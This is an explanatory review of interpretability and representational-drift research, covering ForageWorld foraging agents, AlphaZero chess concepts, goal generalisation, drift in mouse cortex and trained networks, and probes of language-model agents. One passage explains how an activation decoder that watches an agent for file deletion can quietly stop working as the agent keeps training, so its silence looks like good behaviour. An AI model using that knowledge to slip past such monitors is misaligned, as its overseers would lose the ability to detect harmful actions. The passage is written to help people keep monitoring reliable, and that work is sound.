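ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 cells. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which spread out from fixed points and become scarce where the agent has eaten, and it drinks from lakes that never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight. The agent also has to sleep, and it can't move while sleeping. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 steps, and the next one takes place in an arena with a different layout.

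The reward depends only on the agent's condition:

$$r = 0.1 \times \left[1 + s(\text{health}) + s(\text{food}) + s(\text{drink}) + s(\text{energy})\right]$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the quantity is above 5 (half its maximum) and −1 if it is below. When all four quantities are above 5, the agent earns 0.5 per step. The paper describes the reward as positive only in that case, but its formula also gives 0.3 when one quantity is below 5 and 0.1 when two are. The reward has no term for exploring or for remembering places.

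The network has a recurrent layer of 512 units, whose output is used both to choose actions and to estimate future reward. Its training is "model-free", meaning that it doesn't require the network to learn to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. Each training iteration uses 64 steps from each of 1,024 copies of the environment, so the full 3 billion steps take about 46,000 iterations.

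In addition to the usual objectives, the researchers trained the network to output the agent's position relative to the starting point at every step, penalising the squared error. The simulator supplied the true position for this penalty, but the agent never received it as an input.

### From waiting to foraging

Early in training, the agents spent long periods standing still near the starting point, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". Around iteration 20,000, they abruptly began to travel much farther, manage the trade-off between food and water better, and make tools far more often. Their defence against predators improved more gradually. The reward curve only partly reflected these changes.

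The researchers also set pruning to begin at step 20,000, which complicates the timing of the shift. Pruning removed the smallest weights in the recurrent layer, with a target of 90%. The researchers report that pruned and unpruned agents performed and behaved much alike, so pruning probably didn't cause the shift. Plotting the same measures for unpruned agents would show whether it did.

Behaviour also changes within a single episode. In tests, the researchers froze the weights and put the agents in arenas they had never seen. An agent first looped out from the starting point and back, each time in a new direction, until it had covered much of the arena. It then moved more directly between food patches it had already found. Because the weights were frozen, whatever it had learned about that arena must have been in its recurrent state. Agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck in small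 loops and died much sooner.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents to find out what determines which patch an agent returns to. The regression uses an agent's history with a patch to predict whether the agent chose that patch 50 steps before it ate there.

| Variable | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Recency (a lower value means a more recent visit) | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | 0.53 |
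| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.09 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 |
| Earlier meals | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Drinking | 0.01 |

The agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. Every effect except that of drinking was statistically significant, although most were small. The paper describes the effect of time spent at a patch as a mild preference for longer stays, but the coefficient is negative.

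The regression doesn't include the distance to each patch. An agent that walks from cell to cell is usually close to the places it has just visited, so the effect of recency may partly be a preference for nearby food. The choices are clearly not random, but the regression fits them only modestly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.12, where 0 means that the variables add nothing.

### Reading position from the recurrent state

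Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge decoders to predict the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future from only the 512 current activations. They trained each decoder on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the remaining 25%. This is safer than a random split, although each test arena also appears in the training data.

The decoders predicted position relative to the starting point better than the baseline, up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. Their accuracy improved over training and was moderately higher in pruned networks.

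The improvement over training is hard to interpret because each checkpoint's decoder used episodes that the agent produced at that stage. Early agents stayed near the start while later ones roamed the arena, so the decoding task differed between checkpoints. Early agents also died sooner, which limited this comparison to steps 1,000–6,000 of each episode. A better-controlled test would run the same recorded observations through every checkpoint.

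### Is this planning?

According to the paper's abstract, such agents can show "planning-like behavior purely through emergent dynamics". In an account from April 2026, Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and call the decoding of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They argue mainly that the network's activity contains information about where the agent will be, even though the network was not trained to predict the future.

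The added position objective weakens this argument. When the researchers removed it, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. They conclude that the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective was not enough to make the network encode position. The decodable map of space therefore came from the added objective rather than from the need to survive. That objective covers only the present position, however, so information about the future could still be emergent.

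The same experiment raises doubts about how much the agents need this map. Agents trained without the position objective performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and the paper's appendix reports little effect on their movement patterns. These agents may have encoded position in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or found their way by other means, such as recognising what they saw. Either way, the basic pattern of movement doesn't depend on linearly decodable position.

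Smooth movement is also a problem, because an agent that moves one cell at a time will be fairly close to its present location 50 steps from now, whether or not it has a plan. Suppose its position along one axis has a standard deviation of 20 cells, and its positions at two moments have a correlation of $\rho$. The table gives the typical error of three predictions that involve no plan.

| Prediction | Typical error | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
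|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is at its average position | $20$ | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| The agent stays where it is now | $20\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| The present position, shifted towards the average | $20\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ | 8.7 | 16.0 |

The last prediction is the best that a linear decoder can do from the present position alone, and the network was trained to output the present position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their chance baseline only as average displacement, which might mean the first row or the second. A decoder given only the agent's present position would beat both, so the baseline doesn't rule out smooth movement as the explanation. The agents also spent about 26% of their steps asleep. If the decoding included those steps, the future position was often the same as the present one.

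One of their findings bears on this objection but does not answer it. The units that mattered for past positions overlapped with those that mattered for future ones, but the overlap shrank at longer intervals. Decoders that used only the present position should depend on the same units in both directions. However, a network that also encodes its current heading would produce the same result. An agent walking east was probably farther west a moment ago and will probably be farther east soon, so the decoders should give units that track heading weights with opposite signs for past and future, and these weights should be larger at longer intervals.

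Another result may count against planning. Decoding failed when the researchers expressed positions relative to the agent instead of the starting point. If these positions were displacements from the agent's current location, a linear decoder could recover nothing from the activations about where the agent was going beyond its current location. But the paper also describes the positions as relative to the direction of the agent's body. In that case, the values to be decoded change every time the agent turns, which alone might make a linear decoder fail.

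The 2026 account also states that agents plan their returns to food up to hundreds of steps ahead. The decoding extends only to 50–100 steps, and the analysis of patch choices covers only 50, so neither supports the claim of hundreds of steps.

A better baseline would predict the agent's future position from its current location, heading, recent moves and view. If adding the recurrent activity improved that prediction, the activity would contain additional information about where the agent will go, possibly its destination. Researchers could then alter the activity and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

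Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, made a stronger case for emergent planning using Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. They decoded concepts that a plan would need, traced how plans formed in the activations, and tested whether those plans influenced the agent's actions. They conclude that their model-free agent plans. Emergent planning is therefore plausible in ForageWorld too, but the results there mainly show that the network tracks the agent's location.

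### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated when human chess concepts became decodable during the program's training. They followed the network across a million training steps and fitted decoders to each of its 20 main layers, which have 16,384 activations each.

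Unlike the ForageWorld decoders, the AlphaZero decoders used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint. The researchers trained most of the decoders on 100,000 positions and used 30,000 for testing. AlphaZero's own games changed a great deal as it improved, but that couldn't affect the test set. The researchers also fitted every decoder by the same procedure, so a rise in accuracy has to come from a change in the network's activations.

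The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position, so a computer could label every position automatically. A simple concept equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones measure the safety of the king or the mobility of the pieces (roughly, how freely they can move). Many came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116.

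One control was to train decoders on the network's input. The input already lists which piece stands on which square, so a weighted sum of it can count the pieces, and decoding the piece count from a later layer would not be evidence of learning. But mobility depends on which pieces block one another, so a weighted sum of the input can only approximate it. Many concepts were easier to decode from the internal layers than from the input, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

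The other control labeled every position with a random number. Because the researchers had removed duplicate positions, this control has the same strengths and limits as the shuffled labels described earlier.

Many concepts became decodable from AlphaZero's network at about the same time, early in training, and its choice of moves changed rapidly in the same period. A second training run produced a very similar pattern. Although there were only two runs, the similarity makes it less likely that the timing was an accident of the starting weights.

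McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of each position from the human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on material, the total value of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. A network can therefore contain information about a concept for some time before the concept has much effect on its evaluation, and the decoders alone would not have shown this delay. The researchers also found notable differences between AlphaZero's development and the history of human play.

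The researchers note that their decoders show correlation, not causation. Many concepts appear at the same time, but this needs cautious interpretation because the concepts overlap. A player with an extra queen usually has more mobility and makes more threats, so material, mobility and threats could all become easier to decode even if the network had learned only to value material. To separate them, researchers could test the mobility decoder on positions with equal material, or remove the mobility information from the network and see whether its moves change.

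This method can find only concepts that people have already defined. A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched for new ones in AlphaZero, using the system's training history to select complex positions. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it was absent from human games. They then worked with four top grandmasters to test whether people could learn the concepts too.

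### Predicting goals from training history

The foraging and chess studies describe representations after they have formed. Developmental cognitive interpretability is a research agenda that aims to predict them from the agent's training history. Researchers would describe an agent by a few variables, such as how much it values different things, and model how each stage of training changes those variables. Before training an agent, a developer with a good model could estimate how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

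Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea with agents in small mazes. Each maze contained one goal object, such as a red diamond or a black cross, and the agent earned a reward for reaching it. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, producing 96 more agents.

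Finally, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. The 24 objects make 276 pairs, and the researchers ran 100 episodes for each.

The agents' choices between these objects were mostly consistent, even though the agents had only ever seen one goal at a time. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the object with the higher score. They were right for 89.73% of pairs they hadn't used to fit the scores. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did. Agents also often still pursued features of their first-stage goal after training on another.

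Their method for predicting the scores, latent policy gradients, simulates training on a handful of variables in place of the network's weights. In a simplified version, each feature has a value $w$, and an object's score $s$ is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The agent reaches the object with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Simulated training increases

$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the object or not, and $\tau$ sets its weight. The slope of $J$ is

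$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = p(1-p)(1 - \tau s)$$

so training raises the score until $s = 1/\tau$ and then stops. With $\tau = 0.25$, that happens at a score of 4. Each change in the score is divided equally between the object's colour and its shape.

| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
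| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the red cross starts the second stage with a score of 2, because the agent already values red. It needs only 2 more, so red and the cross each gain 1. The value of the diamond doesn't change, since no diamond appears in that stage. If the agent then has to choose between a black diamond and a black cross, it picks the diamond with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, even though it was trained most recently on a cross. With the two stages in the opposite order, the probability is 0.27.

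Brown and Young observed the same effects in real agents. A feature that appeared in both goals gained value, the new feature beside it gained less than it otherwise would have, and reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences. Their full method also accounts for how agents learn some features more readily than others and can confuse similar ones. They tested it on a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with distracting objects in the maze, and report that it also predicts the results of kinds of training history they hadn't used to fit it.

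The preference for shape may not hold elsewhere. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then reliably went for a yellow gem, apparently because it followed colour. That study trained 100 agents from different random seeds. All 108 agents in Brown and Young's main analysis descend from 12 first-stage networks, so they provide less evidence about what agents value after their first goal than their number suggests. A model fitted to one kind of agent and maze may need refitting for another, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models.

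Brown and Young inferred the values in this model entirely from the agents' choices, so a value of 2 for diamonds summarises behaviour and may not correspond to any single pattern in the network's activations. A researcher could look for such a pattern by training a decoder to detect diamonds after the first stage and testing it again after the second. If ablating the direction the decoder found removed the old preference for diamonds but left the agent able to reach crosses, training on the first goal would have left a representation that the agent still used.

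## Do representations settle once behaviour is stable?

An animal that has learned to recognise a smell or find its way around a maze may behave in the same way for weeks, but in many brain areas the response of a single neuron to the same stimulus changes gradually over days or weeks, and the changes add up. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It can also happen in an artificial network that keeps training after its performance has levelled off.

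### Smells in the mouse brain

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from the piriform cortex, an area thought to identify odours. According to their 2020 preprint, they followed 379 units, each taken to be a single neuron, in six mice for 32 days, and every eight days the mice smelled the same four or eight neutral odours, seven times each.

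The responses became less similar as the time between recordings grew. The $R^2$ between them was 0.94 within a day, 0.52 after eight days, 0.31 after sixteen and 0.08 after thirty-two. A linear decoder trained on the first moments of the response identified the odour 74% of the time on the first day and 33% on the last, where chance was 25%. Decoders trained and tested on the same day got only slightly worse over the month, so the activity still carried the information, but in a different form.

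The shape of each unit's electrical spikes hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.97 between the first day and the last, compared with 0.31 between different units. This is evidence against the probe having slowly lost track of its neurons, which would produce a similar result. The representations of some odours also drifted at different speeds in the same neurons during the same sessions, which is hard to explain by a faulty recording.

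Most of these mice had no task, so the evidence about behaviour comes from a separate experiment. Five mice learned that one odour came with a foot shock, and they kept retreating from it throughout the study. The pattern of activity for that odour still rotated by about 1.2 degrees a day, similar to the 1.0 degrees for neutral odours. Two patterns 90 degrees apart are unrelated. But retreating from one smell is a fairly crude behaviour, and another part of the brain may have supported it.

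### Elapsed time and repeated experience

Schoonover and colleagues also gave some mice the same odours every day. The representations of these familiar odours drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, and those of unfamiliar odours by 0.9. When daily exposure stopped after sixteen days, both drifted by 1.0 degrees a day. Experience with an odour therefore slowed the drift, but only while the daily exposure continued.

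The hippocampus seems to behave differently. In the work that van der Veldt and colleagues reviewed, regular visits to a place made its responses change faster. In the mouse prefrontal cortex, *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* found that experience neither sped up nor slowed the change. Responses recorded a week apart changed by similar amounts whether the mice did the task every day in between or not at all, which suggests that elapsed time was responsible.

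Some representations hardly drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found fairly stable responses over months in the bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex, so the drift in the cortex probably doesn't come from that input. Van der Veldt and colleagues mention bats whose spatial responses stay very stable when they fly fixed routes.

In the hippocampus, one area can control drift in another. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus while mice revisited familiar virtual environments, which markedly reduced drift in a downstream area. Drift was also concentrated around transitions between episodes, which is hard to reconcile with neurons changing at random all the time.

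An animal's brain keeps changing between sessions, and the animal has other experiences in its cage, so experimenters cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of experience. With an artificial network, a researcher can count the training updates and control exactly which inputs the network receives between measurements.

### A network with two weights

Drift is possible because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The smallest example has one hidden unit:

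$$h = w_1 x, \qquad y = w_2 h = w_1 w_2 x$$

Suppose the network's task is to reproduce its input, so any two weights with a product of 1 perform it perfectly. With weights of (1, 1), an input of 3 gives a hidden response of 3 and an output of 3. If the weights change to (2, 0.5), the hidden response doubles to 6 but the output is still 3. A decoder fitted before the change would estimate the input as 6. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, its $R^2$ would fall from 1 to 0.

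Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 4.25 for (2, 0.5), so the penalty favours the first pair and removes most of this small network's freedom. A network with more hidden units keeps much more. If $U$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $W$ the weights out of it, then

$$WU = (WQ)(Q^{-1}U)$$

for any invertible matrix $Q$. Weight decay restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections, which leave the sum of squares unchanged. The hidden layer can therefore rotate freely, like the four inputs worked by hand earlier, provided that the outgoing weights rotate to match.

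### Why training noise causes drift

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, can move a network from one of these solutions to another. It updates the weights after each example or small batch, so every step depends partly on which examples happened to come up. Some of these random steps make the average error worse, and later steps correct them. But a step from one perfect solution towards another leaves the error unchanged, so training does not systematically reverse it, and over time such steps add up to a random walk.

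Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked this out for a linear network that reproduces its input. At a solution, a single example only pushes the weights away from the set of solutions. Once they are slightly off it, the next examples also push them a little way along it. For random inputs, the resulting drift rate is

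$$D = \frac{\eta^3 \gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each step), $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay and $n$ the number of input values. $D$ is half the average squared angle through which a representation turns in one training step. Halving the learning rate makes the drift eight times slower. With no weight decay the formula gives no drift at all, because this network could then fit every example perfectly and would have no errors left to learn from.

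The theory also predicts slower drift for a stimulus that the network sees often. Training on the stimulus repeatedly corrects disturbances to its representation, and the rotations of the hidden layer tend to move it less than the others. If one stimulus makes up half of all the training examples, the formula for large networks gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{frequent}}}{D_{\text{other}}} = \frac{16 - 28\alpha + 15\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3}{8(2 - \alpha)} \approx 0.46 \quad \text{at } \alpha = 0.5$$

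where $\alpha$ is the stimulus's share of the examples. This is a comparison within one network. According to the same equations, adding the frequent stimulus makes every representation drift faster than it would have done without it, by a factor of about 3.7 for the frequent stimulus and 8 for the others. A researcher who wanted to test the prediction should therefore compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same network, as Schoonover and colleagues did in the same mice.

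The theory only partly matches the mouse data. In the theory, all the representations rotate together, apart from small fluctuations, so the relations between them should last. In the piriform cortex, however, those relations changed too. Slower drift for familiar odours doesn't prove this mechanism, because *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) reproduces the slower drift with random changes in synapses that learning counteracts.

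### Noise from stimuli that don't matter

In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) found that information a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. The study used four kinds of simple network, two trained by gradient descent and two by Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the activity at its two ends. In all four, the irrelevant part of the input made the representation of the relevant part drift while performance stayed the same.

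For the Hebbian networks, with $m$ relevant input dimensions out of $n$ and weak irrelevant input of variance $\lambda$, the drift rate is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3 \lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m)$$

Doubling the variance of the irrelevant input makes the drift four times as fast, and doubling the number of irrelevant dimensions makes it twice as fast. Once the network has learned the task, an example with only relevant or only irrelevant input causes no change. When an example contains both, the network makes a small adjustment that mixes them, and these adjustments add up to the drift.

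This suggests a way to tell drift caused by learning noise from drift caused by random changes in the weights. Adding output units gives the representation more ways to rotate but leaves less of the input unused. On images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 dimensions, drift from learning noise rose with the number of output units and then fell to zero at 20 units, while drift from strong random weight changes kept rising.

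The mathematics covers only linear networks, but Pashakhanloo also saw faster drift with more irrelevant noise in a nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring. If the same holds for a foraging agent that is still training, changeable scenery could speed up drift in its representation of food. A test would have to account for the fact that changes in the agent's policy also change what it sees, whereas Pashakhanloo's networks drew their inputs from a fixed distribution.

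### Do different learning rules leave a signature?

Agents that learn continually have to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested whether the method used to prevent forgetting affects how representations drift. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, on 20 successive tasks, each with five new categories of picture. After each task, they showed the network the same held-out pictures from the first task and compared its activations with those at earlier checkpoints. They measured the cosine similarity and correlation between matching activation patterns, without aligning the patterns first.

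| Method | How it works | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Responses to the first task's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Trains only on the new task | Forgets them quickly | Learns them | Change as the network forgets |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Protects them | Learns them poorly | Almost frozen |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Penalises changes in the old network's outputs | Retains them better than naive training | Learns them | Drift at an intermediate rate |
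| Replay | Mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into training | Retains them best | Learns them | Drift steadily |

The changes under naive training don't count as drift, because performance on the first task collapsed too. With replay and learning without forgetting (LwF), later layers drifted faster than early ones. Measured by centred kernel alignment, the relations between pictures were much more stable than the individual activation patterns.

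Si and Qin also trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 18 short cognitive tasks, such as comparing two stimuli or responding after a delay. With replay, its accuracy on earlier tasks nearly always stayed at 95% or more. But the correlation between its activity on the same trials at different checkpoints fell to 0.59 when the checkpoints were 17 tasks apart, the longest gap. The time course of individual units' activity changed most (a correlation of 0.43), and their average activity changed least (0.63). Under naive training, states from distant checkpoints were almost uncorrelated.

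The methods produced clearly different patterns in the image network. As van der Veldt and colleagues had expected, methods that penalise weight changes suppressed drift, while replay and methods that constrain only the outputs allowed it. Each result is an average over ten networks with different starting weights.

Si and Qin's results do not show that a learning rule can be identified from the drift it produces. They did not match the methods for how well the network remembered, how well it learned or how far its weights moved, and they used a very strong penalty for EWC. A weaker penalty might have produced drift like that of LwF. In the recurrent network, neither EWC nor LwF worked well enough for a comparison. They also used only one task order, so they cannot tell how much of the pattern depends on it.

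### Does drift help a network learn?

Some researchers think drift is useful. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* presents a model in which gradual drift gives memories a timestamp, so that a decoder can recover the order in which the network reactivated them. Others suggest that drift keeps a network flexible enough to learn, or leads it to solutions that withstand damage better. Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of the changes a network must make to learn new tasks and the compensation it needs to keep the old ones.

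*Drift to Remember* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim that drift is beneficial. Its system, DriftNet, uses noise to keep the weights moving among good solutions. DriftNet averaged 80.2% accuracy on a sequence of image tasks (CIFAR-10), compared with 19.2% for what the paper calls a stable network and 84.3% for a network trained on all the tasks at once.

But DriftNet also saves copies of its weights, sorts them into groups by task, and answers each question with the group whose copies agree most. The stable network keeps only a fixed number of recent copies, so it can lose its solutions to earlier tasks. Much of the gain may come from keeping the old weights. In a small simulation, noise did help the system choose the right group, raising its accuracy from about 50% to 94%. On CIFAR-10, the system chose the right group at least 97.6% of the time at every level of added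 noise tested, including zero, although ordinary training noise remained. An agent that doesn't store old copies of its weights couldn't benefit from drift in this way.

Si and Qin tried to suppress drift by penalizing, during replay, any change in the network's responses to the first task's pictures. The stronger the penalty, the less the representation drifted and the worse the network learned new tasks, while its accuracy on the first task held up. Drift itself may have helped the network learn, or it may have been a side effect of weight changes that new tasks required and the penalty blocked. Si and Qin accept that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

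The simple networks suggest that the answer depends on the kind of drift. In the linear network, let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the product $WU$. Leaving out weight decay, one training step changes $U$ by $-\eta W^\top G$ and $W$ by $-\eta G U^\top$. If the hidden layer has rotated, so that the weights are now $Q^\top U$ and $WQ$, the same example changes them by

$$-\eta\, Q^\top W^\top G \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\eta\, G U^\top Q$$

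These are the old steps, rotated in the same way. The output will be identical at every later step, so the rotation does not affect learning. Stretching does change how fast the network learns. In the network with two weights, a small step changes the output in proportion to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the network learns about twice as fast at (2, 0.5) as at (1, 1).

Most practical networks are nonlinear and lack this exact symmetry, so drift could still affect their learning. To test this, researchers would need to vary the amount of drift while keeping memory, new learning and the total movement of the weights equal, as Si and Qin propose. Until someone does this, the by-product account is the simpler one, since it explains the same results without assuming that drift has a purpose.

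### Decoders that go out of date

Drift is a practical problem for anyone who monitors an agent that is still learning. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates this in deep linear networks. It fits the best linear decoder to the hidden layer, then moves the weights at random among solutions with identical outputs. The decoder soon fails, even though the network's outputs haven't changed.

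Suppose a company uses a decoder to detect when an agent is about to delete files, and continues to train the agent on new work. The agent's later layers can adapt to drift in the earlier ones because they train together, but the decoder's weights stay fixed. It may gradually stop raising alarms, which the company could mistake for good behaviour. Steering vectors and lists of units to ablate can go out of date too. The company should regularly test the decoder on reference inputs with known answers and refit it when its accuracy falls. Freezing the representation would also protect the decoder, but in Si and Qin's experiment that made the network worse at learning.

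A decoder can stay accurate while a representation drifts, as long as the drift is in directions the decoder doesn't use. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* found that, over 32 days of recordings, the changes over time were orthogonal to the differences between contexts. A context decoder fitted to one part of the recordings could therefore still work weeks later. Researchers have to measure how long a decoder stays accurate for each variable and each agent.

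All the mechanisms described here for artificial networks require changing weights, so an agent whose weights are frozen can't drift in this sense, however long it works. If its response to a reference question changes, the cause must be its recurrent state or its input, including any stored notes. The same is true of persona drift, a different phenomenon in which a language model moves away from its trained character during a conversation, because its weights stay the same throughout.

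## What changes inside a language-model agent as a task unfolds?

A language-model agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so any change inside it during a task must come from the text in its context. Almost any added text alters the activations somewhat, so researchers have asked narrower questions, testing whether a model's map of its surroundings changes as it reasons, whether it uses more layers later in a task, whether its activations indicate that it is going to fail, and whether a direction in its activations keeps its meaning over a conversation. None of this work explains a whole trajectory.

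### Decoding a map of a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, some open and some mazes. At each step, the model read the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and moved one cell towards a goal. A search program calculated the shortest routes, so the researchers could mark every move as right or wrong. The model got 97.3% of its moves right in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest.

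The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model reasoned, and again just before it gave its answer. They trained a decoder to take these activations and a cell's coordinates and predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then applied the decoder to every cell to produce a map. When the decoder was a small neural network, it labelled about 70% of cells correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls.

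The outer wall of these grids takes up 40 of the 121 cells when the grid is 11 by 11. A decoder could label those cells from the grid's size and the coordinates alone, so a baseline decoder given only that information would show how much the activations add.

A linear decoder labelled only 39.1% of cells correctly on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the neural-network decoder. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the design of the linear decoder may explain its low score. Even if the activations contain the goal's column $g$ exactly, a cell in column $x$ can be the goal only if $x = g$, and a weighted sum such as $ax + bg$ can't peak at that value because it rises or falls steadily with $x$. Choosing the highest-scoring of several labels lets the decoder fit slightly more complex patterns, but not mark scattered cells. A fairer test would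 use a linear decoder to predict the goal's coordinates directly from the activations.

### Wrong maps and wrong moves

An agent can make a wrong move because it follows a wrong map or because it fails to use a good one. To separate these cases, Arghal and colleagues also calculated the shortest routes on the map decoded from the model before it reasoned. If a move was wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map, they attributed the mistake to the map. This was true of 57.9% of wrong moves on average, ranging from 88.4% in sparse grids to 37.4% in full mazes.

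The published percentages for 15 by 15 grids make it possible to work out roughly how 100 moves divide up.

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the true grid | 66 | 13 |
| Wrong on the true grid | 13 | 9 |

(The numbers add up to 101 because of rounding.)

A wrong map might explain the mistakes in the lower left cell, but the upper right cell contains just as many moves that were right on the true grid and wrong on the decoded map. An agent that relied on the decoded map would rarely make such moves, so either the decoder must often decode the agent's map incorrectly, or the agent must often use something else. Across all grid sizes, the moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%).

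Many of the apparent explanations could also be due to chance. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves lie on a shortest route. Even a map with the goal in a random place would therefore make up to half of the wrong moves look right. The researchers could estimate this effect by adding random errors as large as the decoder's to the agent's and goal's true positions on the grid, then counting how many wrong moves look right.

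Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map fits poorly because it reduces the model's vague representation of location to single cells. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. However, adding candidates makes more moves count as correct, so a fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of nearby candidates.

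They also tried to change the agent's move by patching in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the decoder had found the map. Patching all layers at once did change the move, but at the grid's own tokens this is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. The model can reread the grid while it reasons, so it may not need the copy of the map that the decoder found.

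### Before and after reasoning

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid towards the next action.

The rise is unsurprising, because the reasoning text usually leads up to a chosen move and the second recording comes right after it. The fall has several possible causes. The reasoning puts more text between the grid and the second recording, so irrelevant text of the same length might have a similar effect. The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers fitted a new decoder to the later activations. If they reused the old one, the map could still have been there in a different form.

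The evidence for long plans is weaker than it looks because agents often repeat their previous move. Before the agent began reasoning, the decoder predicted its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, far more than the 0.1% expected from random guesses. But if each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time, a decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy and repeated that prediction would get all five right in about 10% of cases ($0.415 \times 0.7^4$).

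The prompt shows the current grid but no earlier moves, so the experiment can't show whether a map builds up over a task. In another version, the researchers hid the cells the agent hadn't yet seen, so it would need to use its earlier experience. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made most of the same mistakes. The researchers left this version for future work because they couldn't tell whether the agents lacked the ability or weren't pursuing the goal.

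### Do later turns use more layers?

Each layer of a language model adds a contribution $C_l$ to a running total of activations, so $h_{l+1} = h_l + C_l$. A researcher can skip layer $s$ by leaving out its contribution, then measure how much the contributions of later layers change.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used this method on single questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the computations for later tokens. The models they tested did not use deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions that needed more reasoning steps.

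Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, applied the method to agents that researched topics, wrote code or worked with tables over several turns. They define the effect of layer $s$ on a later layer $l$ as

$$E(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde{C}_l \rVert}{\lVert C_l \rVert}$$

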